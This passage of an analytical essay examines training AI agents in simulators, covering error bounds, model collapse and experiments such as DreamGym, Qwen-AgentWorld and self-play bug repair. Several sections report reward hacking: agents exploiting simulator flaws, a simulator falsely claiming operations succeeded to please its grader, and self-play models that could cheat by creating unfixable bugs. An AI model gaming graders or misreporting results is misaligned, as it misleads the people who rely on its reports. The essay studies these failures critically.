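Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to settle a burst-pipe claim and gets 90 per cent of simulated claims right. If the simulator's error is 0.1 per cent per step, the agent is guaranteed to get at least 85.1 per cent of real claims right. If the error is 1 per cent per step, the guarantee falls to 50.5 per cent. If the grader also gives the wrong verdict on 3 per cent of simulated claims, each guarantee falls by another three percentage points.

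*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses the same rate of decay but measures error on a scale twice as large. It corrects an older result, the simulation lemma, whose standard proof keeps adding errors at the full rate even after the simulator has gone wrong in every possible case. For long tasks, the older bound can exceed the largest possible gap.

The error can vary from step to step. If 45 of the 50 steps use a mock claims system that behaves exactly like the real one, only the other five contribute to the gap. With an error of 1 per cent in each of those five, the gap can reach 4.9 points. If the five steps are messages from a simulated homeowner, with an error of 10 per cent in each, it can reach 41 points, slightly more than with a 1 per cent error at all 50 steps. Coding the software precisely is therefore worthwhile, but it can't make up for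 a poor imitation of the homeowner.

The formula is hard to apply to conversation because total variation counts "I'll appeal" and "I'm going to appeal" as different responses. Compared word for word, almost any simulated homeowner is very far from a real one. A developer can group messages by meaning, but then has to assume that the agent and the grader treat all wordings in a group the same.

The formula also describes the worst case. Lobel and Parr show that an error can do this much damage by constructing an example with two versions of an environment. In one, an agent that starts in a good state stays there forever. In the other, it has a small chance at each step of falling into a bad state it can never leave. Some insurance errors are also permanent, such as paying a fraudster who then disappears, but most are not. If the simulated plumber replies on Tuesday and the real one on Wednesday,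 the agent will probably reach the same settlement, and an agent that misreads a message can often ask again. The real gap may be far below the worst case, and only a test on real claims can measure it.

### Agents that learn the simulator's mistakes

The argument so far treats the agent as fixed, but training changes it and steers it towards whatever the simulator rewards. Suppose simulated homeowners accept low offers whenever the letter opens with an apology. Clerks would rarely discover this, so the fault would hardly affect a test of their performance in the simulator. An agent that tries thousands of letters will discover it, and training will then make it open every letter with an apology, even though real homeowners would appeal the low offers.

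Lobel and Parr show how much a simulator's errors can affect the choice of agent. The simulator may score the best agent too low and a worse one too high, so the agent that wins in simulation can score below the best agent in real work by up to twice the largest gap between simulated and real scores. Over 50 steps, that shortfall can reach 9.8 points at an error of 0.1 per cent per step and 79 points at 1 per cent.

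*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a simulator as exploitable if one way of behaving scores better than another in simulation but worse in reality. It proves that this is essentially unavoidable in an imperfect simulator when the agent has a large set of behaviours to choose from, though training won't necessarily find a damaging error. Under a looser definition, which tolerates some misranking, exploitation can be avoided for tasks up to a certain length, called the "safe horizon".

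*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates faults in the scoring from faults in the environment because they usually need different repairs. For example, the developer has to change the grader if it gives higher marks to longer letters, but has to fix the mock claims system if it lets an agent close a claim without paying it.

Agents can learn to exploit a simulated person too. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a paper on generating practice tasks, includes an experiment in which a language model played the user. When the model's replies varied little, the agents' training scores rose faster and higher, but the agents got worse at the tasks themselves. They had learned which phrasings drew favourable replies from that model. More varied simulated users reduced the problem, although variety alone doesn't make simulated users more like real ones.

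Exploitation also explains why a simulator can become less accurate as training goes on. Developers usually fit a simulator to records of how people behaved, such as clerks settling claims. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the simulation lemma in which the error depends on the simulator's accuracy on those records and on how far the agent's behaviour has moved away from them. A simulator might predict responses to letters like the clerks' with 99 per cent accuracy but be useless for letters no clerk would write. The developer can keep the agent close to the clerks' behaviour, which limits how much it can improve on them, or collect real responses to the agent's new behaviour. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) recommends changing how the simulator learns, because tighter proofs won't reduce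 the error.

### A published guarantee

One of the best-known systems for training agents in simulation comes with a proof that real performance will improve. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, describe DreamGym, in which a language model plays websites and household environments. An appendix contains this guarantee, here in words:

real improvement ≥ improvement in the simulator − allowance for the size of the training update − allowance for simulator error

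The allowance for simulator error is:

2 × [ε_R ÷ (1 − γ) + 2γ × R × ε_P ÷ (1 − γ)²]

In this formula, ε_R is the largest error in the reward for a step, ε_P is the largest total variation error in a response, and R is the largest possible reward per step. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less, so 1 ÷ (1 − γ) acts as the effective length of the task, which is about 50 steps when γ is 0.98.

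Chen and colleagues don't work through an example, but their theorem is easy to apply. With γ at 0.98, a perfect grader and a response error of 1 per cent, the allowance is 196 per cent of the highest possible total score. An agent's score in the simulator can't improve by that much, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With a response error of 0.1 per cent, the allowance is 19.6 per cent. For a 50-step task, the formula from the previous section, doubled because it applies to the agent both before and after training, gives 79 points at 1 per cent error and 9.8 points at 0.1 per cent.

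The allowance for the training update is also large. The theorem measures an update by its KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the agent's choices have changed. For an update of just 0.0001, the allowance is 98 per cent of the highest possible score, even with a perfect simulator.

Chen and colleagues say that both simulator errors "can be made very small" with little training data, but they give no measured values alongside the proof. They did have a language model rate 100 simulated runs from 0 to 2 on qualities such as consistency and factual accuracy. Such ratings can expose a bad simulator but can't show that its error is below one in a thousand. The agents' good results in the experiments are better evidence for DreamGym than the theorem is.

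The theorem is more useful as a guide to design. Chen and colleagues point out that the two errors concern rewards and the consequences of actions, which a simulator can get right without reproducing every detail of a web page. DreamGym therefore replaces pages with short text descriptions. This partly avoids the problem of exact wording, provided that the descriptions keep everything that affects the outcome. The simulator still learned from several thousand recorded runs in each environment, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a simulator built without such records.

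### Training on a model's own output

Simulators can also go wrong over generations, when models train on data from earlier models, a problem that became widely known as "model collapse". *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites the best-known demonstration, by Shumailov and colleagues (2024), who found that repeated training on unfiltered model output shifts the data away from the original and makes it less varied. In simulated insurance claims, unusual cases would disappear first, leaving only common ones such as a pipe bursting under the kitchen sink.

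Suppose a developer wants to know the average burst-pipe settlement and has 200 real ones, with a standard deviation of £5,000. The standard error of the estimate is £354. The developer then generates 200 artificial settlements around that estimate, with the same spread, discards the real ones, makes a new estimate and repeats the process. Each round adds its own sampling error, so the variance of the tenth estimate is ten times that of the first. Its standard error is £1,118, and the error keeps growing without limit as the process continues.

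If the developer keeps all the batches, real and invented, and averages over the whole collection, each new batch has less influence. Generation g adds only 1/g of its sampling error, which multiplies the original variance by:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the standard error never exceeds £453. The limit appears in the title of *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), which defends keeping the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues likewise conclude in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that accumulating real and synthetic data avoids collapse rather than just delaying it.

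*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) disputes this, maintaining that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) sides with Gerstgrasser and colleagues but quotes opponents who believe that the damage persists unless the synthetic share of the data shrinks towards zero. The dispute is partly about words, because researchers have no agreed definition of collapse, as Yi and colleagues note. In the settlement example, accumulation keeps the error from growing without limit, but the estimate is still worse than the £354 the developer started with. Someone could call that a success only if they wanted to avoid disaster rather than learn from the invented data.

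Developers, however, usually discard synthetic examples that fail some check before training on the rest. Yi and colleagues studied the effect of this filtering in linear regression, a statistical model simple enough to analyse mathematically. Their verifier accepts or rejects each example by comparing it with a range of estimates of the truth, and the centre of that range may be somewhat off. In the short run, filtered data can improve the model, because it reduces random error by more than it adds bias. In the long run, the model converges on the centre of the verifier's range. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges but not where it ends up.

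Yi and colleagues saw a similar pattern with an image generator. They trained it on 500 real images of handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. When a verifier filtered that output, the final digits looked comparable to those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, the digits degraded badly. But the verifier added information that wasn't in the 500 images. If the verifier for an insurance agent wrongly treats every old stain as proof of a slow leak, early training may still improve the agent's letters, but further rounds will train the agent to make the same mistake.

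Stricter checking doesn't always help, even when the verifier knows the truth. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) also uses linear regression, with a verifier that accepts an answer only if it is within a set tolerance of the correct one. Halving the tolerance reduces the inherited part of the squared error about sixteenfold when training adjusts the whole model, the tolerance is small compared with the random variation in the answers, and enough answers pass. The starting error shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each round of training.

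When training adjusts only part of the model, as developers often do to save money, tightening the check first lowers the error and then raises it, because fewer answers pass and errors in the part left unchanged affect which ones do. If a model's answers vary too little, the check also tends to select cases that the model already handles well. An insurance agent would then practise mostly on easy claims, however good the check was. Sheen and Zhou found that adding some randomness to the answers can help for this reason, though too much makes things worse. These results come from linear regression, which is far simpler than a language model, so they indicate the direction of each effect but not its size in practice.

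### When simulation can replace real records

For an insurance claim, the answer depends on what determines the correct response at each point.

| Part of the work | What determines the correct response | What simulated practice needs |
|---|---|---|
| Applying the policy and doing the arithmetic | Written rules | The policy wording, but no past claims |
| Using the claims system | A program | A copy that behaves the same way |
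| Writing to homeowners and plumbers | How people behave | Real replies to fit and check the simulator |
| Detecting staged damage | What fraudsters do | A grader whose knowledge comes from real cases |

Even in the last two rows, a developer may need far fewer real records than simulated claims. If the chance of an appeal depends mainly on how far the offer falls below the amount claimed, a few hundred real outcomes could be enough to estimate that relationship. The agent could then practise on millions of simulated claims. Simulation saves the most real data when the unknown part of a task is simple but its consequences take a lot of computation to work out. It saves little when the developer is missing many unrelated facts, such as the tricks that local fraudsters use.

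Proving that a simulator is accurate enough can take a lot of real data. If simulated software matches the real software in all of about 3,000 randomly chosen comparisons, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the mismatch rate is below 0.1 per cent. Simulations of people are harder to check, because people's replies vary. If about 20 per cent of homeowners appeal, it takes roughly 6,000 real outcomes to estimate that rate to within one percentage point, and that covers only one kind of offer. The developer would have to repeat this for the unfamiliar letters that the agent starts writing after training. Testing the finished agent directly on about 400 real claims takes much less real data than using these bounds to predict the result.

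## Experiments that compare simulated with real training

Several research groups have trained an AI model in a simulator, trained a copy in the environment that the simulator imitates, and compared the two. The "real" training is usually practice in the original software of a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems), and many benchmarks are themselves artificial. WebShop, for example, is a mock online shop, though it lists 1.18 million real products and people wrote its 12,087 shopping requests. The experiments can still measure how much worse a model performs after practising on simulated responses, because the researchers can test it in the original software.

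### How DreamGym produces practice

Chen and colleagues at Meta built DreamGym from a simulator, a memory and a task generator. Its published guarantee was too loose to ensure any level of performance, but the system did much better in experiments than the guarantee required.

The simulator is a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, trained on recordings of sessions in the original environment. Each recording is a series of transitions, which consist of what the agent saw, what it did and what happened next. A stronger model explained why each action had its result, and the simulator learned to write such an explanation before its response. If an agent in the simulated shop clicks on a pair of shoes, the simulator uses the shopping request and the session so far to generate an explanation of what should follow, then a short description of the next page. At the end of the session, it gives a reward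 of 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if not.

The memory starts with real transitions. Before each response, the simulator looks up the stored transitions most similar to the current situation and uses them as examples. DreamGym adds simulated sessions to the memory during training, so the examples still match the agent's behaviour as it changes. But the simulator generated those sessions, so they can't correct its mistakes about the original shop.

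The agents learned through two reinforcement learning methods, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In PPO, the older method, a second model learns to estimate how well the agent is likely to do from each point in a task, and training favours steps that turn out better than the estimate. GRPO, whose formula appeared earlier, has no second model and compares attempts at the same task with each other, so it needs to start the task from the same point repeatedly. That is easy in a simulator but awkward on a live website, where an order placed in one attempt would still exist during the next.

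The task generator looks for tasks with mixed results, which GRPO needs, by calculating this value for each task:

value of a task = average of (reward of an attempt − average reward)²

A task that the agent completes in four of eight attempts has a value of 0.25, the highest possible. One success in eight gives 0.11, and eight successes give zero. The generator writes new variations of the high-value tasks, and a cap on the variations' share of training ensures that the agent still trains on the original tasks.

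These are the success rates for agents based on Llama-3.1-8B. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores through text commands. WebArena contains working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service.

| Environment | Imitation of 20,000 real transitions | GRPO on 80,000 real transitions | GRPO in DreamGym only | DreamGym, then GRPO on 5,000 real transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
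| WebShop | 35.1% | 65.0% | 63.9% | 75.0% |
| ALFWorld | 68.0% | 70.9% | 66.3% | 75.9% |
| WebArena | 5.5% | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.7% |

Chen and colleagues say simulated practice performs on par with real practice in WebShop and ALFWorld. They tested three models with both GRPO and PPO in each environment, for a total of 12 comparisons. Agents trained only in simulation did worse than agents trained in the real environments in ten of them. The average shortfall was 1.7 percentage points in WebShop and 5.6 in ALFWorld, so "on par" is a fair description of the WebShop results but overstates the ALFWorld ones. Agents trained in simulation with 5,000 real transitions added beat those trained entirely on real practice in nine comparisons and came within 1.2 points in the other three.

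In ALFWorld, plain imitation of 20,000 real transitions did slightly better than practice in DreamGym alone (68.0 against 66.3 per cent). In WebShop, practice in DreamGym alone scored 63.9 per cent, nearly double the 35.1 per cent from imitation. One possible reason is that shopping well requires searching, comparing and backtracking, which an agent learns better by trying than by copying successful sessions.

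The WebArena result can't show how good the simulator's responses were, because the real training had engineering problems. Chen and colleagues could run only four servers for it, which limited it to four attempts at a time. Some sessions failed to run properly, and WebArena's own grader misjudged some tasks. The agent trained under these conditions passed about 10 of the 165 test tasks, and the one trained in simulation passed about 15. A developer with the same engineering problems would be better off with the simulator.

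Chen and colleagues also misstate this result in their November 2025 text. They write that agents trained only in DreamGym succeed on more than 30 per cent of WebArena tasks, but the highest success rate in their results table is 14.5 per cent. Their abstract says that DreamGym beats every alternative by over 30 per cent, which matches the table if it means a relative improvement.

### The real data behind "zero"

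Chen and colleagues count only the real transitions that an agent practises on, so their figure for simulation-only training is zero. This count leaves out the recordings used to build the simulator. They used 3,600 recorded sessions for WebShop, including 1,600 by people, 5,200 for ALFWorld and 4,800 for WebArena. Many of the WebArena sessions came from the best agents on its public leaderboard. A session often has about ten transitions, so the number of real transitions in these recordings can be roughly estimated.

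| Environment | Real transitions behind the simulator | Total after adding 5,000 | Saving against 80,000, as reported | Saving with the simulator's data included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 36,000 | 41,000 | 94% | 49% |
| ALFWorld | 52,000 | 57,000 | 94% | 29% |
| WebArena | 48,000 | 53,000 | 94% | 34% |

The recount understates the simulator's advantage if the developer trains more than one agent, because the same simulator can be reused for each. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each agent has to collect its own experience. Training all six WebShop agents in the original shop took 480,000 transitions. Building the simulator once and giving each agent 5,000 real transitions took about 66,000, which is 86 per cent fewer.

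The simulator may also need fewer recordings than it was given. With 10,000 recorded transitions, agents still succeeded on more than half of WebShop tasks. But that is well below the 63.9 per cent they reached with more recordings, so the extra data improved the result.

Recordings are also easier to get than live practice. An insurer could share logs of past sessions in its claims system without letting an untrained agent deal with real customers. DreamGym is therefore a promising way to use existing records, but it is less useful to a developer who has none.

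Two more agents would have shown more clearly how far DreamGym reduces the need for real data, one that practised on only 5,000 real transitions and one that practised on the same 41,000 or so that went into DreamGym and its follow-up training. Without them, it is hard to tell how much of the 75 per cent success rate in WebShop came from simulated practice and how much from the short period of real practice.

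Some of DreamGym's information came from a stronger language model rather than from simulated or real practice. That model, which already contained a good deal of information about how online shops work, was the original source of the simulator's written reasoning. When Chen and colleagues removed this reasoning, success in WebShop fell from 63.9 to 55.8 per cent. Removing the task generator instead reduced it to 57.3 per cent, and removing the memory to 59.2.

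### Simulating software without running it

A developer who can't run the original software can't record thousands of sessions in it either. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes Simia, a system mainly from Microsoft and the University of Washington that relies on a strong model's general knowledge instead of recorded sessions. Simia uses OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini as simulators, with no special training. A prompt supplies the list of tools, the workplace rules, the response format and an example session. When an agent looks up an airline customer, the simulator makes up an address, date of birth and membership level that fit the conversation.

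Simia uses the example sessions as seeds to generate more. Li and colleagues turned 76 sessions of office work into 30,000, about 5,000 sessions of airline and retail customer service into 90,000, and 668 sessions of other computer tasks into 15,000. AI models had produced the seed sessions too, but the software's responses in them came from running the benchmarks. Simia therefore did not need to run the software during training only because someone had already run it to make the seeds.

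Li and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on equal numbers of seed and simulated sessions. The two kinds of session worked about equally well on office tasks and general computer tasks, and the simulated sessions worked better on customer service. Adding more simulated sessions increased their advantage. Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, scored an average of 35.7 per cent after training on the customer service seeds and 49.3 per cent after training on the 90,000 simulated sessions. On general computer tasks, the gain was only two points, from 40.6 to 42.6.

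Part of the improvement may have come from better teacher models. GPT-4 produced the seeds for general computer tasks, whereas the newer GPT-5 and o4-mini produced the simulated sessions. On the customer service test, GPT-5 scored 67.6 per cent and o4-mini 63.2 per cent, while Qwen3-8B scored 23.8 per cent before training. A small model trained to imitate a much stronger one can improve a lot even if the invented customer records add nothing.

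The office tasks allowed a more direct comparison. They come from OfficeBench, a benchmark that combines applications such as Word, Excel, calendars and email. Li and colleagues took a version of Qwen2.5-7B already trained on simulated sessions and trained two copies further by reinforcement learning, on tasks that each involved one application. One copy trained in the original software, and the other trained with o4-mini simulating both the software and the grader. They then tested both copies on tasks that needed two or three applications.

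| Training | Success with two applications | Success with three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Practice in the original software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Practice in the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based simulators, calls this result counterintuitive and suggests that simulated responses may be more consistent and easier to learn from than those of real software. In an example from Li and colleagues, the original software returned a short, fixed error message when the agent tried to schedule a meeting at a bad time. The simulator explained that the meeting overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent then chose another time.

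That would make the simulator more useful for training without making it a more accurate imitation. A developer could get much the same benefit by adding helpful error messages to the original software during training. Comparing the simulator with that version would show whether simulation contributed anything else. An agent used to explanations may struggle with software that doesn't give any, although these agents coped well enough in the test.

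The difference is small. Judging from the percentages, the test sets had about 51 and 55 tasks, so the simulator's advantage is roughly five tasks out of 106. Two equally good agents could easily differ by that much by chance. The experiment is reasonable evidence that simulated practice did no worse than real practice here, but not that it did better.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* calls the loss of accuracy that occurs as an agent moves beyond the behaviour its simulator learned from "hallucination drift". One remedy is to restrict what the simulator can write, for example by making it produce web page code that a browser can display. This makes the output more reliable but less varied.

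### A simulator with ten million recordings behind it

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a simulator trained on far more real data, with more than 10 million recorded sequences of actions and responses. These cover command lines, programming tools, web search, websites, Android phones, desktop computers and other software tools that agents can call. The main source was AI agents carrying out automatically generated tasks in working software, and the team added public logs and the company's own archive of agent sessions. Most of this material shows how software responds to commands, and collecting it didn't require records of people doing their jobs.

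Training had three stages. The model first learned to predict recorded responses, along with text on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. It then learned to reason before each prediction, and finally it was trained to predict responses by reinforcement learning. During the last stage it learned to get higher grades from the language model that graded it by adding claims that the operation had succeeded and every field was correct. The Qwen team countered this partly by having programs check some of the predictions.

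A grader model, GPT-5.2, compared 2,170 of the simulator's predictions with the real environments' responses and rated each prediction on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. This is a stricter check than the ratings of DreamGym's simulator because the grader could see the correct responses. The largest version of Qwen-AgentWorld scored 58.7 out of 100 on average, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. This version of Qwen-AgentWorld scored 68.5 on programming tools but only 37.8 on web search, the lowest-scoring area for every model. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five criteria. These ratings aren't error rates, so they can't be used in the formula for accumulating errors.

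Training the simulator on one kind of software also improved its predictions for others. After training on command-line sessions alone, its rating rose from 20.2 to 32.0 for web search and from 52.0 to 63.5 for programming tools. The Qwen team concludes that the simulator learned general facts about how environments respond. But the improvement appeared within the first ten training steps, which is very quick for learning how a search engine behaves, so the simulator may have learned mainly what form of answer scores well with the grader.

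### Why the starting state matters

The team then used the simulator to train agents to use software tools. Simulated practice alone helped little, so they added control instructions, which set how the simulator behaves in a particular session. One instruction for a simulated command line specifies that the computer has only 2 gigabytes of free disk space, so a large software package should download normally and then fail to install, with the correct error message. Other instructions make a service fail occasionally, spread results over several pages, or complete only part of a batch of operations.

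The agents were tested in working software on two benchmarks. Tool Decathlon covers multi-step tasks across 32 applications, and MCPMark has 127 tasks in services such as the note-taking program Notion.

| Test | Before simulated practice | After uncontrolled simulation | After controlled simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Decathlon | 32.4% | 31.5% | 36.1% |
| MCPMark | 21.5% | 24.6% | 33.8% |

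The gain on MCPMark was uneven. Success rose from 28.6 to 47.6 per cent on database tasks and from 25.0 to 42.9 per cent on Notion tasks, but stayed at 17.4 per cent on GitHub tasks. The agent still failed every browser automation task.

The Qwen team attributes the poor result of uncontrolled simulation to a lack of information about the environment. The response to an action usually depends on what the environment already contains. If an agent requests a list of unpaid invoices, general knowledge about accounting software isn't enough to determine which invoices are in the database, so the simulator has to make some up. It may then return contradictory results if the agent repeats the request, or generate a database in which the task has no solution.

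For controlled training, each prompt described the tools, the hidden contents of databases, the permissions, and the state the software should be in at the end. The team extracted this information from real sessions in which strong models had solved tasks. The control instructions therefore made practice harder in useful ways and also gave the simulator details from a successful real session. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, so it can't show that the added difficulties alone produced the gain.

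The need for a detailed starting state seriously limits simulations of company work. A developer may be able to describe a standard claims system from its manual, but the manual doesn't contain ten years of customer histories with typing errors, duplicate accounts and half-finished claims. The developer has to get those histories from the insurer or invent them, and invented histories may lack the problems that make the work difficult.

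A simulator can produce more training environments from a smaller collection of real starting states by varying them. The Qwen team made 4,000 simulated environments from a small pool of recorded sessions from OpenClaw, an open-source agent that handles email, files and calendars. With a simulator trained for the purpose, practice in these environments raised an agent's scores on two related tests from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. With an ordinary Qwen model as the simulator, the first score rose by only 1.3 points and the second didn't improve.

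### Invented worlds and a live search engine

Qwen-AgentWorld's predictions were least accurate for web search, yet simulated search practice produced some of its best results. The team achieved this by creating about 1,000 invented worlds instead of imitating the real web. Each world has a database of 300 to 500 rows. One contains a ranking of smartphones sold in 2029, with real brand names and made-up models. Another possible premise is that 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030, for which the simulator writes matching news articles and population records.

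Each simulated world starts with real documents on a subject. A model designs a database with a similar structure and fills it with invented facts. A program then queries the database for an answer, and a model writes a question that leads to it. Grading is easy because the answer is already known.

When the facts are invented, the agent also has to search, because it can't answer from what it remembers of the real world. And it can't mistake a false search result for a real fact, as it might if the simulator returned invented news about an existing company.

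Control instructions made the simulated search engine return summaries that hinted at relevant information without giving the whole answer, so the agent had to open pages and combine what it found. The team then tested the agent on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks that involve gathering information from the web into a table. The score, F1, combines the share of the agent's entries that are correct with the share of the required entries that it found. After practice in the invented worlds, a mid-sized model's score rose from 34.0 to 50.3 per cent, and a much larger model's rose from 70.1 to 74.0 per cent.

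The team also trained the mid-sized model with a live search engine. Over the first 60 training steps, its score reached 45.6 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for simulated training. Both agents learned to make fewer searches. The agent trained in simulation went from opening about 2.5 pages per task to 4, while the one using live search dropped to 1.5, because real search summaries often contained enough information to make opening the pages unnecessary.

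The agent trained with the simulator did better because the simulator's less realistic results forced it to practise a skill that helps on WideSearch and that live search let it neglect. A developer could try hiding part of each summary from a live search engine to get the same effect, but *Qwen-AgentWorld* doesn't test this. Sixty steps is also a short run, and the live-search agent might have caught up later. The experiment shows that a developer can teach search methods with invented facts, but not that simulated search results are generally better for training than real ones.

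The distinction between method and fact also applies to office work. An agent could learn to cross-check an invoice against a policy using only invented companies, since the method is the same in all of them. But it couldn't learn from them what plumbers in a particular city charge.

Another experiment suggests that the recordings can also improve an agent without simulated practice. The Qwen team trained an agent to predict recorded responses, then tested it on ordinary tasks. Its WideSearch score rose from 33.4 to 46.2 per cent. That was most of the gain that a nearly identical starting model got from practice in the invented worlds. Success on a test of command-line work rose from 33.3 to 39.6 per cent. The agent had apparently learned to anticipate the results of its actions. Any claim that simulation saves real data should therefore account for how much the same data could improve an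 agent directly.

### Inventing the tasks but not the software

In programming, invented work can be combined with real software, because a developer can run the software as often as needed. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a model invent work on real software. Their agent practised by damaging existing programs and then repairing them.

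The model starts with a repository, the collection of files that makes up a software project. It works out how to run the project's tests, then removes or reverts code so that tests fail. It also removes or weakens tests to hide the damage. Automatic checks confirm that the tests passed on the original code, that some fail on the damaged version, and that every damaged file contributes to the failure.

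The same model, with different instructions, then tries to repair the program. It receives the missing tests, which specify what the program should do, but no plain-language description of the bug. The reward is +1 if the repair passes all the tests and −1 otherwise. A failed repair can become the starting point for a new task, which resembles how programmers introduce new mistakes while fixing old ones.

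The model also gets a reward for inventing a bug, based on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

reward for a valid bug = 1 − 1.8 × s, if some attempts succeed and others fail

Training favours bugs that are difficult but possible to fix. With eight attempts at each bug, a valid bug scores 0.775 if one attempt fixes it, −0.575 if seven do, and −0.8 if all or none do. A bug that fails the validity checks scores −1. A simpler reward based only on whether the bug was valid worked almost as well.

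For comparison, Wei and colleagues trained a copy of the model on bug reports that people had written or selected, with the matching tests. Both copies used the same repositories and training settings. They were tested on SWE-bench Verified (500 problems) and SWE-Bench Pro (731), which describe software problems in ordinary language. Practice on self-made bugs raised the model's success rate by 10.4 percentage points on Verified and 7.8 on Pro, and the model stayed ahead of the copy trained on human material throughout. The gain on Verified is well above the test's noise of about two points. It is also a form of transfer, since the model had never practised with written bug reports.

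This is the strongest evidence in this group that invented tasks can replace tasks written by people. But the training data still contained much human work, because people had written the programs. Running the tests also gave true results, so no simulator was needed to predict them. The agent learned least when the researchers simply asked the model to insert bugs, which produced trivial changes to single lines. It learned most when some bugs came from reversing changes in the project's history, a record of problems that programmers had fixed.

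Wei and colleagues wouldn't remove this grounding, because a model rewarded for setting hard tasks can cheat by making a program fail at random and then scrambling the code so that nobody can find the fault. It can also keep making one narrow kind of task harder, such as multiplying ever longer numbers, without teaching anything else. They recommend basing tasks on large and varied collections of real material and stopping training before the model perfects such strategies. They also advise against using self-play to improve communication with people, because two copies of a model could settle on a way of writing that works only between them.

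An insurer could do something similar by taking a correctly settled claim, introducing a mistake, and training an agent to find it. The original file would supply realistic details and the right answer. But the method works much better for errors in arithmetic or policy wording than for errors of judgement about people, which no test program can check.

### Keeping predictions tied to results

A computer can also produce the results of AI research experiments, but running them is expensive. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) describes a way to train research agents on predicted results. The agent proposes several solutions to a task, and a language model predicts the score each would get if run. Training then favours solutions whose predicted scores are above the group's average. The researchers use the same underlying model for the agent and the predictor, and warn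 that its predictions can differ from real results.

The method in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) therefore runs real experiments at every training step and adjusts the scale of the predictions to fit the results. This can correct a model that is too optimistic overall, but it preserves the ranking, so it can't correct the order of two solutions when the model has ranked the worse one higher.

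*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* proposes a different correction, which is to run a few of the solutions with the highest predicted scores and give the predictor the results to use in later predictions. This concentrates real experiments where mistakes do the most damage, since training pushes the agent towards whatever the predictor overrates. An insurer could similarly have clerks check the simulated settlements with the highest grades instead of a random sample.

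### From benchmarks to jobs

These experiments stop well short of results in use on the scale of success measures set out earlier. WebShop, ALFWorld and OfficeBench are artificial, so doing well on them shows that practice in one artificial setting carried over to another. In the customer service test, GPT-4.1 plays the customer. Tool Decathlon and MCPMark use working software, WideSearch uses the live web, and the programming tests use problems from real projects. None of the experiments measured whether professionals would accept the agent's work or what happened after someone used it.

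The choice of tasks in the benchmarks also favours simulation. Almost all the tasks have an answer that a program can check, such as the right product, the right table or a passing test. This allows precise comparisons of training methods but leaves out the kind of work for which good graders are scarcest.

Within those limits, the results bear on several predictions on which Reed and his opponents disagree. DreamGym's agents needed far fewer real transitions after simulated practice than agents without it, contrary to the prediction that they would need nearly as many. The difference shrinks when the recordings used to train the simulator are also counted, as Reed would expect.

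Practice at one task carried over to similar tasks but not to very different ones. An agent trained in the simulated WebShop did better on WebArena than an agent that had learned by imitating WebArena sessions, though the second agent scored very low. Agents trained in either web environment performed much worse when moved to household chores in ALFWorld.

DreamGym's results also allow a rough check on whether simulation picks the right training method. In WebShop and ALFWorld, GRPO and PPO ranked in the same order after simulated and real practice in four of six cases. In the clearest case, GRPO led by about 20 points after both kinds of practice. The order reversed in the other two cases, where the methods were within two or three points of each other after real practice. In WebArena the order reversed in all three cases, but after real practice the methods differed by only about two tasks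 out of 165. A simulator may therefore be good enough to reject a much worse method but still be unreliable for choosing between two good ones. For Forethought's plan to work, such comparisons would have to hold for entirely new learning algorithms and across much more varied work.

Every system here also started with real information about the environment it was tested in, or about very similar ones. DreamGym had recorded sessions, Simia had tool descriptions and seeds, Qwen-AgentWorld had millions of software responses, and the programming agent had the software itself. Developers can collect much of this by letting agents use software, without waiting for people to document their work. That makes software the easiest part of a job to simulate. Customers' reactions and professionals' judgements are harder to simulate, because an agent clicking through a program can't produce records of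 either.

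## Experiments that train agents in invented companies

Office work involves software, customers, company rules and somebody who judges the result. Several research groups now simulate all of these together by inventing a company and training agents to work in it. An invented company has no private records to protect, but its builders have to supply everything that real records would have contained, either by paying experts to write it or by having a language model generate it.

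### How people build an invented company

Corecraft Computers is a fictional online shop for PC parts, where an agent works in customer support. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) explain how they built it and what an agent learned there. They work for Surge AI, which sells environments like this to AI developers and so has an interest in showing that such environments are effective.

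The builders started from the tasks they wanted agents to practise and added only the records and tools those tasks needed. Surge AI's workers wrote more than 2,500 linked records of 14 kinds, including customers, orders, products, warranty policies and support tickets. For example, an agent might have to find a customer's order, then the product, then the warranty terms to tell her whether her graphics card is still covered.

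The agent has 23 tools. Some search the shop's records, others change them (for instance, by processing a return), and one checks whether a set of PC parts is compatible. Corecraft is a simulator written in code, and each attempt at a task runs in its own copy of the shop.

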